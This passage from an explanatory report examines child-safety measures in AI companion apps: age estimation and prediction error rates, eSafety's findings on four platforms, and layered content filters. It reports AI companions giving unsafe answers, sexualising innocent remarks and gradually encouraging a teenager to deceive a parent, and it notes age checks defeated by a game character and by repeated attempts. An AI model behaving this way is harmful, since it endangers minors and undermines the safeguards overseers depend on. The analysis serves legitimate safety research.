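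Hanaoka and colleagues found that accuracy also depended strongly on sex, region of birth and age, and on how these combined with the quality of the picture. A company could therefore choose software that is accurate on average but unfair to some of its users. For example, the software might overestimate the ages of girls from one region and so fail to flag more of them as minors, or underestimate the ages of men from another and so ask more of them for documents.

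These gaps have narrowed in newer software. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, which covers the May 2026 results, reports that Innovatrics had reduced its mean error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years. It also reports that Onfido, a program submitted by Entrust, wrongly treated 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men as too young. These rates were among the lowest NIST had recorded, but the rate for men was more than twice the rate for women. The article does not give the ages or the cut-off used to calculate these percentages, so they cannot be applied directly to a companion app.

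The best age estimation program for one service may be a poor choice for another. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the rankings change with the ages that matter most, the users' demographics, the image resolution and the cut-off. For example, the software that is best at recognising 17-year-olds may not be the best choice for a service that wants to keep out children under 13.

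Users can also try to fool the camera. In NIST's main tests, Hanaoka and colleagues did not measure the effect of disguises, cosmetics or letting people try again in front of the camera. In 2025, PC Gamer got past Discord's face check by pointing the camera at a character in the video game *Death Stranding*. Many services ask users to move their head or open their mouth to show that a live person is there, and the game character could do both.

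Repeated attempts are another problem, because estimates for the same person vary between pictures with expression, lighting or glasses. If a 17-year-old had an independent 10% chance of passing on each attempt, three attempts would give her a 27% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9³). In practice, the attempts are not independent, because a girl with a very young face will look young in every picture. But a test on single photographs will still understate how many minors are missed by a service that allows unlimited retries.

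### Challenge 25 and a cut at 18

Services can allow for imprecise estimates by setting the cut-off well above the legal age. British shops use a policy called Challenge 25, under which staff ask anyone who looks younger than 25 for identification before selling them alcohol. Similarly, online users whom the software estimates to be 25 or over get access immediately, and everyone else needs a further check, usually of a document.

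NIST measures how well this works with a *false positive rate*, FPR(*x*, *y*), which is the share of *x*-year-olds whose estimated age is at least *y*. For Challenge 25, the important figure is FPR(17, 25), the share of 17-year-olds who are estimated to be 25 or older and so would get in without a further check.

In the May 2026 results, software from the German company Dermalog had the lowest error rate in one Challenge 25 test, at 1.7%, plus or minus 1.0 percentage point. In the first results, from 2024, error rates ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% on photographs from immigration offices and from 13.0% to 33.0% on those from border crossings. The latest software is clearly better, but the 2024 figures also show that a typical program or a poor photograph can produce a much higher error rate than the best in the table.

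Facial age estimation misses 1.7% of 17-year-olds in a Challenge 25 test. The cutoff in that test is 25, so the software has to overestimate a 17-year-old's age by eight years to miss her. The miss rate would be higher with a cutoff of 18, because an overestimate of one year is enough and errors of that size are routine.

A simple model shows how large the difference is. Suppose that a program's errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with a mean absolute error of 2.5 years. The standard deviation is then 2.5 × √(π/2), or about 3.1 years, which gives these results:

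| Cut-off | 17-year-olds who pass as adults | 20-year-olds who need a further check | 30-year-olds who need a further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 26% | Almost none |
| 21 | 10% | 63% | 0.2% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 94% | 6% |

In the model, the same software wrongly passes more than a third of 17-year-olds at a cut-off of 18 and 0.5% at a cut-off of 25. Real programs will differ, and Dermalog's figure of 1.7% is more than three times the model's. This could mean that real errors include more large overestimates than a bell curve would. Younger children are easier to catch. About 10% of 14-year-olds would pass in the model at 18, and practically none at 25.

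The extra protection burdens young adults, who are an important part of the audience for companion apps. At a cut-off of 25, nearly every 20-year-old needs a second check. Most people aged 18 to 24 are still asked for a document, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Those who have no accepted document, or do not want to show one to a companion company, lose access.

A buffer also only moves the decision to the next check, so if a service accepts a sibling's passport there, some of the 17-year-olds whom the camera stopped will still get in. A service that advertises a Challenge 25 result but sets its cutoff at 18 gets none of the protection that the result measures. NIST publishes separate results for a legal age of 18, which are the ones to compare when a service uses no buffer.

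### Predicting age from behaviour

Most users don't have to do anything for age prediction. A model uses a person's account activity to calculate a score, which can be thought of as the probability that the person is a minor. The company treats the account as a minor's if the score is above a chosen threshold.

OpenAI began introducing an age-prediction system for ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the account's age, the times of day when someone is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age as signals. The company's help page also lists the general topics of conversation. A single message about a maths resit at four in the afternoon, followed by silence until school ends the next day, is weak evidence that the user is a minor, but months of the same pattern are stronger evidence.

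The model can only use signals that tend to correlate with age. A teacher preparing lessons on the school syllabus may look like a pupil, as may a 40-year-old studying for school exams she missed. A 17-year-old who writes software at midnight may look like an adult. Role play makes the task harder because "I'm thirteen" may be the user's real age or a character's line, and a teenager playing a 30-year-old detective will write like that character.

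OpenAI says ChatGPT defaults to a safer teen version when the system is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information. That version restricts sexual, romantic and violent role play, among other things, but the person can keep using ChatGPT. Age predictions can change, so an account that has had adult settings for months may move to the teen version. The user then gets an email and an invitation to verify their age.

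Adults can appeal through Persona with a live selfie or a government document, and may need both in some countries, including Italy. The selfie check also estimates age, so a 19-year-old who looks younger may fail it and need a document. Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. Verification is not available to every account, according to the help page.

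Soon after the system's release, some adults complained that it had put them in the teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that they were frustrated and worried about the privacy risks of proving their age. The complaints show that the system mistakes some adults for minors, but not how often. It is even harder to use complaints to count the minors it misses, because a 15-year-old with adult settings has no reason to object.

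The best-known figure for minors whom age checks miss comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" that would allow erotic text. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI* cites the newspaper's report that the system classified about 12% of minors as adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* adds that the error rate was 12% "at times" and that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely that month, partly because of internal concerns and technical problems.

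The number of minors who had adult settings is probably not 12 million (12% of 100 million), because many teenagers give their real age when they sign up and go into the teen version whatever the model predicts. If the 12% came from a test on all minors, fewer than 12 million would end up with adult settings. If it came only from minors who claimed to be adults, the total would depend on how many minors made that claim.

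A company also needs to know users' true ages to calculate an error rate. Stated ages are a poor guide because the minors it most needs to find are those who lied. People who have verified their age with a document are a better reference group, but few minors among them will have pretended to be adults. The two accounts of the newspaper's report do not explain how OpenAI established the true ages behind its figure. They also don't give the share of adults wrongly flagged as minors, which could be very small or very large in a system that misses 12% of minors.

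The rate may have changed since then. OpenAI said in January that it would keep refining the model, but its current help page gives no error rate, only a statement that age prediction "is not perfect".

In an independent test in August and September 2026, researchers at the Youth AI Safety Institute created ChatGPT accounts with a stated age of 19 and used them as teenagers might. None of the accounts switched to the teen version over many days of repeated testing, even when testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT's replies acknowledged this. The institute also reports that its testers never received a request to verify their ages.

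The test does not provide an error rate that can be compared with the 12%. The institute does not say how many adult-registered accounts it used, all of them were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a test account lacks the months of ordinary use that the model partly relies on. But that lack of history also counts against OpenAI, which had promised a safer default when information is incomplete, as it clearly is for a new account. A teenager who has just signed up with a false age may have adult settings at least until the model has more data on how they use ChatGPT.

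The chatbot and the age model are separate parts of the service, which may explain why ChatGPT could acknowledge that a user was 13 without the account changing. A company could connect them so that a plain statement of age triggers a check, but it would then have to deal with role play, jokes and parents writing on behalf of a child.

Character.AI took a similar approach when it closed open-ended chat to minors. It built its own age model and combined it with outside tools, including Persona. TechCrunch reported in October 2025 that the model analysed how people behaved on the platform, and that the company planned to use face and document checks when that was not enough. Character.AI had unusually rich data, since it knew which characters people chose and what stories they made up with them. But adults and teenagers may enjoy the same anime characters, so liking them is weaker evidence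 of age than talking about homework. The company gave no error rate when it announced the model.

Predicting age from behaviour means most adults don't have to provide a document or a selfie, but it requires analysing everyone's behaviour, including that of adults who would never have had to prove their age. In a companion app, the data most useful for predicting age may also be the most private. ChatGPT users with eligible accounts can avoid the analysis by verifying their age, which means giving a selfie or a document to Persona instead.

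### What the error rates mean for a million accounts

The number of people each kind of error affects can be hard to see from percentages. Imagine a hypothetical service with 1,000,000 accounts, 10% of which belong to minors. If its age model misses 12% of the minors, the rate in the Wall Street Journal's report, and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, an invented figure, it will miss 12,000 minors and flag 45,000 adults.

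| True age | Treated as a minor | Treated as an adult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 88,000 | 12,000 | 100,000 |
| Adult | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
| Total | 133,000 | 867,000 | 1,000,000 |

The service gives 12,000 minors adult settings and 45,000 adults teen settings. Although it flags only one adult in twenty, adults make up about a third of flagged accounts (45,000 of 133,000) because it has nine times as many adult users as minors.

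The model classifies 94.3% of accounts correctly, but a service that treated every user as an adult would classify 90% correctly while identifying no minors.

How many of the flagged users are adults depends on the audience as well as on the model. If *p* is the share of accounts that belong to minors, *m* the share of minors whom the model misses and *f* the share of adults whom it flags, then

share of flagged accounts that belong to adults = (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *p*(1 − *m*)]

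With the same error rates on an adults-only app where 2% of users are minors, the model would flag 49,000 adults and 17,600 minors, so about three-quarters of the flagged accounts would belong to adults. On an app where half the users are minors, adults would hold about 5% of the flagged accounts. Support staff at the first app might therefore think the model much less accurate than staff at the second would, even though it is equally good at telling adults from minors on both.

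The company can change the error rates by moving the threshold, without improving the model. If it flags only accounts that very probably belong to minors, it will flag fewer adults but miss more minors. Flagging accounts on weaker evidence has the opposite effect. The figures in the first and third rows below are invented, but they follow the usual pattern.

| Threshold | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults' share of flagged accounts |
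|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 25% (25,000) | 2% (18,000) | 19% |
| Middle | 12% (12,000) | 5% (45,000) | 34% |
| Strict | 5% (5,000) | 15% (135,000) | 59% |

Moving from the lenient to the middle threshold catches 13,000 more minors and flags 27,000 more adults, or about two adults for each extra minor. Moving from the middle to the strict threshold catches only 7,000 more minors and flags another 90,000 adults, or about 13 for each extra minor. The minors still unidentified at the middle threshold are those whose behaviour looks most like an adult's, so the model can catch them only by also flagging many adults.

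Whether it is acceptable to flag 13 adults to protect one more minor depends on what happens to each of them. The harm is modest if the adults lose romantic role play until they take a selfie. It is much greater if they lose access to a companion they rely on, or have to give their legal name to a company they don't trust. Similarly, a missed 17-year-old who uses ChatGPT for coursework is at less risk than a missed 13-year-old in a sexual role play, though each counts as one error.

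Appeals change the totals again. If half of the 45,000 flagged adults in the middle row prove their age, the other 22,500 remain in the teen version, some because they would rather not upload anything. Minors can appeal too. If 10,000 of the 88,000 flagged minors try a selfie check and a fifth of them look old enough to pass, 2,000 more get adult settings, and the number of missed minors rises from 12,000 to 14,000. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has verified it, so a 16-year-old who gets through an appeal on ChatGPT may be harder to catch afterwards than one who never appealed.

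## How messages to and from a persona are filtered

An age check only determines which rules apply to a user. The service still has to control what the persona writes, and no single filter is enough. Companies shape the model before anyone chats with it, check messages during the chat, and rely on users and staff to find some of what gets through.

The most detailed public account of these layers comes from Australia. In October 2025, eSafety asked Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI (a site for user-made characters) what they had done to protect children between July and September that year. The companies were legally required to answer, but eSafety did not test their answers, which it published in March 2026.

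Suppose the 15-year-old fails her maths resit too. She writes to her vampire persona, "Failed again. Dad will kill me. I can't face tomorrow." The model drafts a reply in character, "Then stay with me. The night asks nothing of you." Whether this reply is kind or dangerous depends on what she meant by not facing tomorrow. Each filtering layer processes a different part of the exchange.

| Layer | What it works with | What it lacks |
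|---|---|---|
| Training and tuning | Large collections of earlier text | This user and this conversation |
| Character review | The vampire's name, greeting and description | Anything the vampire will write later |
| System prompt | Standing rules, which the model receives along with the chat | Any means of stopping a reply that breaks them |
| Check on the user's message | Her new message, perhaps with earlier ones | The reply, which does not exist yet |
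| Check on the reply | The draft reply, perhaps with earlier messages | Her tone of voice and her life outside the chat |
| Human review | Chats and characters that someone reported or software flagged | Everything else |

### How this differs from moderating posts

On a social network, the company decides which of its users' posts to remove, but in a companion app, the company's own model writes half of the conversation. The company can check a reply before the user reads it, and it can change the model to make similar replies rarer. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined the policies of 14 social media platforms with built-in AI tools and found that all of them set rules for what those tools produce. The paper interprets this as the platforms accepting more responsibility for the tools' output than for users' posts.

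Hash matching, one of the most reliable methods of moderation, also doesn't work on generated text. Social networks use it to find illegal images by calculating a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each uploaded file and comparing it with the hashes of images that people have already confirmed as illegal. A persona's reply has no earlier copy to match, because the model writes a new one each time and can describe the same scene in many different ways. Matching still works on pictures that users upload. Character.AI told eSafety that it ran a matching tool called PhotoDNA on uploads, and Chub AI used a similar detector on some of its models.

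*Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026) tested characters on 16 platforms with 5,000 questions on subjects such as crime, fraud and sex. On average, 65.1% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. Of the two platforms that eSafety also covered, Character.AI had the third-lowest rate of unsafe answers among the 16 and Chub AI the fifth-highest. The results for character platforms do not support the argument in *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) that chatbot moderation is probably much more effective than social media moderation because one company controls both the writing and the checking.

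The researchers chose questions that tend to draw unsafe answers, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary chats, and some of the unsafe answers may have suited a fictional villain. But the gap between character platforms and general models is too large to dismiss. Companies may also have a commercial reason not to close it, because the most popular characters gave unsafe answers more often than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms. The difference was statistically significant on eight of those 13.

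### Controls before the first message

The earliest control is the choice of training text. Character.AI and Chai told eSafety that they used classifiers to find sexual exploitation of children, self-harm and pornography in training data. A company that builds on someone else's model may not know what that model was trained on. Chub AI used only models that online communities had already adapted. It trained 56% of them further, but checked the added text for child sexual exploitation in only 11% and never checked it for self-harm or pornography.

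Character.AI, Chai and Nomi also trained their models on users' past conversations. This can make replies more natural, but a model trained on unscreened explicit chats will tend to produce more explicit replies. All three companies reported some screening. Chai also used a "Family Friendly Score" to penalise toxic replies during training. Its earlier reward models had worked in a similar way, favouring replies that kept people chatting.

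*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) calls this kind of tuning "passive" moderation, in contrast to "active" moderation, which stops a particular reply. Tuning makes certain replies more or less likely in every conversation but rules none out. Wei and colleagues suggest that platforms may weaken a model's original safety training when they tune it to stay in character and talk more freely.

The next check is on the character itself. Character.AI requires creators to fill in only a name and a greeting, so a reviewer may have little information to assess. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) confirmed that the site blocked some slurs and profanity at this stage, but its researchers found and reported a chatbot described as a "pedophile". Chai told eSafety that it removed characters from its public feed and default search when its classifiers flagged them as inappropriate for children. Nomi blocked certain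 keywords and did not let users share characters. JanitorAI, another large character platform, warns creators that it may remove a character whose age is vague or contradictory.

A character's harmless description is weak evidence that it will behave harmlessly. Parents and experts interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) described friendly-looking characters as a black box. One gave the example of a young person who mentioned wanting to draw, and the companion responded by taking them in its arms.

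Platforms could also estimate how a character is likely to behave. Wei and colleagues found that a character's occupation, personality and relationship to the user all correlated with how often it gave unsafe answers, and they trained a model to identify the less safe characters. Its F1 score was 0.81. If P is the share of flagged characters that really are less safe, and R the share of less safe characters that the model flags, then

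F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If precision and recall were equal, both would be 0.81, so about one in five flags would be wrong and the model would miss about one in five of the less safe characters. That is too inaccurate for automatic deletion, but the flags could help reviewers decide which characters to check first.

The system prompt is the easiest control to change, because new wording takes effect without retraining. After the period that eSafety examined, Nomi added a hidden instruction to every companion to reject child sexual exploitation and encouragement of self-harm. The model receives such rules together with the chat, so they can influence a reply even when no single message contains a suspicious word. But they only make some replies more likely than others, and the character description can have the opposite effect. For example, a companion may be told to discourage risky behaviour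 but also to play a vampire who lures mortals into the night.

### Checks on the message and the reply

The simplest check outside the model is a blocklist, which looks for particular words. It is fast and predictable. A list containing "kill" would flag the girl's message because of what she wrote about her father, but would miss "I can't face tomorrow".

A classifier instead scores the text for each kind of content. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, groups OpenAI's moderation categories into harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The service sets a threshold for each category and acts when a score reaches it. Character.AI told eSafety that it had adjusted the classifiers in its under-18 version to filter out more text, which meant that they would also filter out more innocent text.

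Some newer classifiers are language models that work from written rules. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes two. Meta's Llama Guard takes a list of unsafe categories and labels a text safe or unsafe, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy written by the developer and explains its decision. A company can change a rule for these classifiers by rewriting a paragraph instead of collecting thousands of new examples.

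Checking the user's message first can stop a harmful request before the model receives it. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025) describes Aila, a lesson-planning tool for teachers that works this way and blocks users who repeatedly trigger the check. But only a check on the reply can catch cases where the user writes something innocent and the persona turns it sexual, as with the young person who wanted to draw.

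Developers also have to decide how much of the conversation each check receives. Aila's check on replies receives neither the model's instructions nor the teacher's request, so that neither can influence the result. This suits a lesson plan, which should be acceptable on its own. But the vampire's invitation to stay would probably pass the same check, because the worrying part is in the girl's message.

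Reading more of the conversation helps a filter catch harm that builds up slowly. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which tests companions over many turns, uses a judging model that reads the whole dialogue. It counts the dialogue as unsafe if any reply is unsafe, even if the character later behaves well. A live filter has less time than a test run on finished conversations, because the user is waiting for a reply.

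Two checks catch more than one, though often less than their separate error rates suggest. If *a* is the share of harmful exchanges that the check on messages misses, and *b* the share of those missed exchanges that the check on replies also misses, then

share that reaches the user = *a* × *b*.

If both rates were 20%, an invented figure, 4% of harmful exchanges would get through. But the exchanges that the first check misses are often the subtle ones, so the second may miss a larger share of them than of harmful exchanges in general. If *b* were 60% instead, 12% would get through. The two checks may also disagree about the same exchange because they receive different text.

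On some platforms, a great deal gets past the filters. In the test by Wei and colleagues, characters that were not supposed to produce adult content gave unsafe answers to an average of 46% of the questions about it. The safe answers usually weren't refusals, and on most of the character platforms, refusals made up a smaller share of the safe answers than they did for most of the general-purpose models. The characters often gave a safe answer without any sign of filtering.

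### What the service does with a flagged message

Once a check has flagged something, the service has to do something about it, and users notice this part most.

A filter can withhold a persona's reply and show a standard notice instead. When Character.AI filtered a reply, a pop-up told the user to follow the company's rules, even though the company's model had written the offending text, so a teenager who had done nothing wrong could feel accused. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company usually warns the user or stops the model from responding, may prevent anyone from sharing the chat, and rarely bans accounts.

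Some services instead discard a draft reply and send a safer one, so the user may never know that a filter acted. Chai told eSafety that it used a reward model to prevent harmful replies from the models it hosted. When Chai switches to a different model after a flagged message, the girl's sarcastic vampire could suddenly take on the impersonal tone of a help page while she is talking about her father.

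Penalties for users were inconsistent, even for the most serious material. Nomi suspended people for seven days if they repeatedly tried to generate child sexual abuse material, a penalty eSafety considers inadequate. Character.AI banned or suspended users when new material of this kind appeared in the model's reply, but not when it appeared only in the user's message. Chub AI said it removed such images from users' prompts, reported them to an enforcement authority and deleted the account. Neither Chai nor Nomi said it reported such material to the authorities or to the US clearing house for these reports.

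### Responses to signs of self-harm

If a user seems to be in danger, blocking the message is not enough, because it leaves a distressed person with only an error notice. In December 2024, Character.AI announced a pop-up directing users to a suicide helpline, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). By the period eSafety examined, the pop-up appeared for any user whose message contained a term from a list related to suicide or self-harm. In the under-18 version, a classifier also checked the model's replies, so it could direct a teenager to help even when her own message contained no listed term.

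The other three did less. Chub AI did not check users' messages for self-harm. Nomi said that a well-trained model learns to recognise distress and respond with empathy, and so treated the companion as the safeguard. This may produce a warmer answer than a pop-up, but it does not ensure that the user sees a helpline number, and it relies on the same model whose mistakes the safeguard is meant to catch.

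It is unclear from eSafety's report whether Chai directed users to help when it detected self-harm. The report lists Chai among the services that did not, but also includes Chai's statement that its substitute model provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". Chai may have meant supportive text rather than a referral to a crisis service.

Chai and eSafety also disagree about *sentiment analysis*, software that assesses whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. eSafety recommends it for detecting when a conversation starts to go badly, but none of the four companies used it. Chai rejected it as "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". The objection has some merit, since a user can enjoy a tragic love story that contains many negative sentences. Chai instead used *intent classification*, which tries to identify what the user wants from the conversation.

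The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The software eSafety has in mind includes language models that take account of context and coded phrases, so it does much more than count gloomy words. Neither side has published how many distressed users either method misses. The pop-up works only if the young person acts on it, while alerts to parents involve a different choice about privacy.

### User reports, moderators and penalties

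When the automatic checks fail, the service depends on someone reporting the problem. eSafety asked each company how many reports worldwide it had confirmed as breaches of its own terms during the three months.

| Service | Pornography | Child sexual exploitation | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 3,164 | 1,527 | 642 |
| Chai | 504 | 8 | 28 |
| Chub AI | Not in its terms | 47 | Not in its terms |
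| Nomi | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Character.AI has by far the most reports, but it was also much larger than the other three, so the number of reports does not show that it was the most dangerous. Herbert and colleagues' survey found that 5% of Australian children had used it, compared with 1% for Chai and less for the other two. Wei and colleagues put its website at more than 100 million visits a month, about ten times Chub AI's 10.6 million.

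For every million monthly visits, Character.AI confirmed up to 15 reports of child sexual exploitation over the quarter and Chub AI about four, so size alone does not explain the difference. All of Chub AI's confirmed reports in the table concerned drawings and came from *trusted flaggers*, people or organisations with recognised expertise. None came from ordinary users, who may have found nothing, not looked for a way to report what they found, or liked it.

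A service with strict rules, an obvious reporting button and busy moderators will record more breaches than a lax one with identical chats. A report counts only if it concerns something the company forbids, and Chub AI's terms did not mention pornography or specifically prohibit encouraging self-harm. Nomi's users could not share characters, so no stranger could come across a disturbing one and report it. A company also has to employ someone to confirm reports.

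Character.AI had 37 people working on trust and safety, including 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. If no report was counted twice, they confirmed 5,333 reports in 92 days, or between three and four a day per moderator. Their workload was larger than this, because the figure excludes reports they examined and rejected. eSafety considered the team small for the number of users. Chai counted 6.5 people, some of them engineers who spent only part of their time on safety. Chub AI and Nomi had no dedicated safety staff, though Nomi had only seven employees and said they shared the work.

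Unlike the automatic checks, reviewers can read the text around a flagged line and consider whether a character keeps producing the same problem. If they confirm a breach, Character.AI's guidelines allow it to remove content, warn or suspend the user and, in serious cases, permanently ban them or contact the police. ConductAtlas' *Character.AI Community Guidelines* notes that the guidelines describe no appeals procedure.

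Reporting works badly if users can't find the report button or nobody acts on their reports. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, concluded from its own tests that ChatGPT's reporting system fell short of basic expectations (Brandstätter, 2025, *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*). In a companion app, the only person who can report a reply is often the user who is enjoying the conversation.

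### The four services compared

| Safeguard, July–September 2025 | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked users' messages | On all models | Not on 22% of models | For child sexual exploitation only, by blocklist, on 56% of models | For child sexual exploitation on 67% of models; for self-harm and pornography on 50% |
| Checked replies | On all relevant models | Not on 11% of models | No | On some models |
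| Tested models by trying to make them fail | All | Yes, before release and regularly afterwards | Some | Some |
| Directed users to help when their messages suggested self-harm | Yes | No, according to eSafety | No | No |
| Dedicated safety staff | 37, including 16 moderators | 6.5, moderators not counted separately | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are shares of each service's models, not of its conversations. A service may use one model for nearly all its chats and others for pictures or rare tasks. Nomi did not check messages to its proprietary model for self-harm or pornography, or its main proprietary model's replies for pornography, so the gap may have affected far more than half of its conversations. Nomi's percentages are also consistent with only six models, and those of Chai and Chub AI with nine, so a single model can change a figure by 11 to 17 percentage points.

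Nomi's row for replies is vague because eSafety gives conflicting figures. It reports in one passage that Nomi did not check replies for self-harm on 17% of its models, and in another that Nomi checked them on only 17%. The figures for pornography conflict in the same way. In both passages, half of the models had no check for child sexual exploitation.

Chai's remaining gap was a model hosted by an outside partner, which checked users' messages but not the model's replies. Chub AI relied on choosing models it thought were less likely to produce adult content, and did not filter their replies.

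The testing in the table is called *red-teaming*. Staff or outsiders deliberately look for messages that make the model break its rules, and the company then tries to fix the weaknesses they find. Companies responded differently to the results. Chai retrained its classifiers after failures and Nomi held back models that failed its self-harm tests, while Chub AI changed nothing as a result of testing in those three months.

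No company gave error rates that could be compared. Chub AI had none, while Nomi had stopped recording some and did not know others. Chai rated its tools' errors as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it measured performance in other ways, including *precision*, the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, and *recall*, the share of harmful items that the classifier caught. These are the right measures, but eSafety's report does not include the results, so the table can show that a check existed but not whether it worked.

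eSafety's head, Julie Inman Grant, has since made a similar point about online services in general. In November 2026, she argued that companies' policies and assurances cannot establish whether safeguards are effective and that regulators need the power to examine the systems themselves, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

### What the companies changed afterwards

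Character.AI made the largest change by closing open-ended chat to minors. It also introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and began developing sentiment analysis, which it had lacked. Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids* reports that the Commissioner credited the company with "taking important steps to uplift its safety practices".

Chai improved its reporting system and began redirecting messages linked to certain harms as users sent them. Since 8 March 2026, Australians have also needed a paid subscription to chat on Chai. This requirement keeps out children without access to a card, but it does not verify age. Nomi improved its detection of child sexual exploitation and self-harm and promised further age checks.

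Chub AI withdrew from Australia altogether. eSafety presents this as a result of its enquiries, although its report gives the withdrawal date as 1 October 2025, two weeks before the formal notices. Chub AI blocks Australian users by their internet address, which a virtual private network (VPN) can disguise. Before it withdrew, it had hidden some companions from Australians behind a message that read, "By law, some content is restricted in your country. Please use a VPN".

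## Why the same content rule gives different results

A service that runs every layer of filtering can still block a line one evening and send almost the same line the next. For example, a companion app might have the rule "A persona must not encourage a minor to deceive a parent". Whether a reply breaks this rule can depend on what came before, whether the conversation is a story, what language the user writes in and which version of the model is running.

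### Context, fiction and gradual change

A 15-year-old's AI companion, playing a vampire, writes, "Go on, then. I won't tell." The reply is a joke if she has just said that she wants the last slice of cake, but it encourages a lie if she has said that she wants to tell her father she passed a maths resit she failed. A filter that receives only the reply has to treat both cases alike, so it will either block the joke or allow the encouragement to lie.

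*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten ways risk can depend on earlier messages. A pronoun may refer back to something dangerous, or several harmless fragments may be harmful when combined. An unrelated exchange can come between a warning sign and the request it explains. New information can also change the right answer, as when a user who wants to share a friend's photo mentions that the friend never agreed.

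Fiction causes a different problem, because characters may do things that the app should not advise users to do. In a detective role play, a persona might play a girl who tells her mother she is at the library and goes looking for clues. This doesn't encourage the user to lie, but if the user asks, "Would that work on my mum?", an approving reply would break the rule. A filter that blocks every fictional lie would ruin most adventure stories, while one that exempts all fiction would miss that reply.

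*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested how well 20 language models could classify 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. In one role play, captors drag the user's character away while the companion's character escapes. The human annotator considered this harmless, but some models labelled it physical aggression. The written definition partly supported that label, because it covered chatbots that "simulate" physical force. The annotator had made an exception for fiction, but the rule did not include one.

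The models differed widely in how often they wrongly flagged the 465 harmless conversations. Mistral Medium 3 flagged 90% of them and a small Qwen model only 3%, but the Qwen model put 53% of all the conversations in the right category. GPT-4o was the most accurate overall, at 86%, and still flagged a quarter of the harmless ones. These error rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary chats, because Ren and colleagues kept only conversations that at least four of six models had already flagged.

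A scene can also change gradually. On Monday, the vampire suggests keeping a birthday surprise from the girl's father. On Tuesday, it suggests waiting until after the weekend to mention a bad mark, and by Thursday it is helping her explain where she was after school. If a classifier scores the four evenings' replies at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5, the filter never acts, although anyone who read the whole week's replies would see the direction.

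### Characters, languages and human judgement

On platforms where users create the characters, a character's role can conflict with the content rule. A pirate who "laughs at rules and never tells grown-ups the truth" is likely to encourage deception more often than a blander character on the same app with the same filter.

The choice of character affects the results of safety tests. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), researchers collected 1,586 exchanges from Character.AI. They chose two fairly neutral romantic characters because others in the catalogue, such as "Alice the Bully", could have inflated the rate of harmful replies.

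Slang is a problem for filters because it changes faster than training data. "Just cap to your mum" means "just lie to your mum", but a classifier trained on older text may read "cap" as "hat". A filter built mainly for English may also miss the same advice in Welsh, or flag a harmless Welsh idiom. Translating the rules only partly solves this. Wang and colleagues built their Chinese test around local matters such as gifts to livestreamers, "youth mode" settings and messages between class teachers and guardians, which a translated American test would probably leave out.

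People also disagree about what a rule means. One rater might decide that "Don't tell Dad about his party" breaks the rule on deception, and another might think that absurd. Affection, romance and violence leave even more room for disagreement. "I missed you today" could come from a friend or a boyfriend, and a sword fight might be suitable for a 15-year-old but not a 9-year-old. The parents and experts in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* considered the young person's age, maturity and intentions, as well as the character's age. Of these, a filter may have reliable information only about the character's age.

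Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If they agree on 80% of conversations and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Ren and colleagues report a kappa of 0.59 between their annotator's first labels and the models' most common answers. The annotator then revised the labels using the models' answers as a reference, so the final labels were not independent of the models they were used to test.

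When raters disagree about borderline replies, a classifier trained on their labels tends to score those replies near the middle, where a trivial change of wording can move them across the filter's threshold.

### Meta's rules on romantic chat

Companies write detailed guidelines partly so that raters will make the same decisions. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on one such document from Meta, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which was about 200 pages long and defined acceptable and unacceptable output for the company's chatbots. According to Global News, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including its chief ethicist.

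Meta's chatbot rules called it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They did not allow chatbots to describe sexual actions to a child in role play, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children*. Because romantic and sexual content differ by degree, two raters could both follow the rules and still disagree about whether a long embrace was permitted romance or the start of forbidden sexual action.

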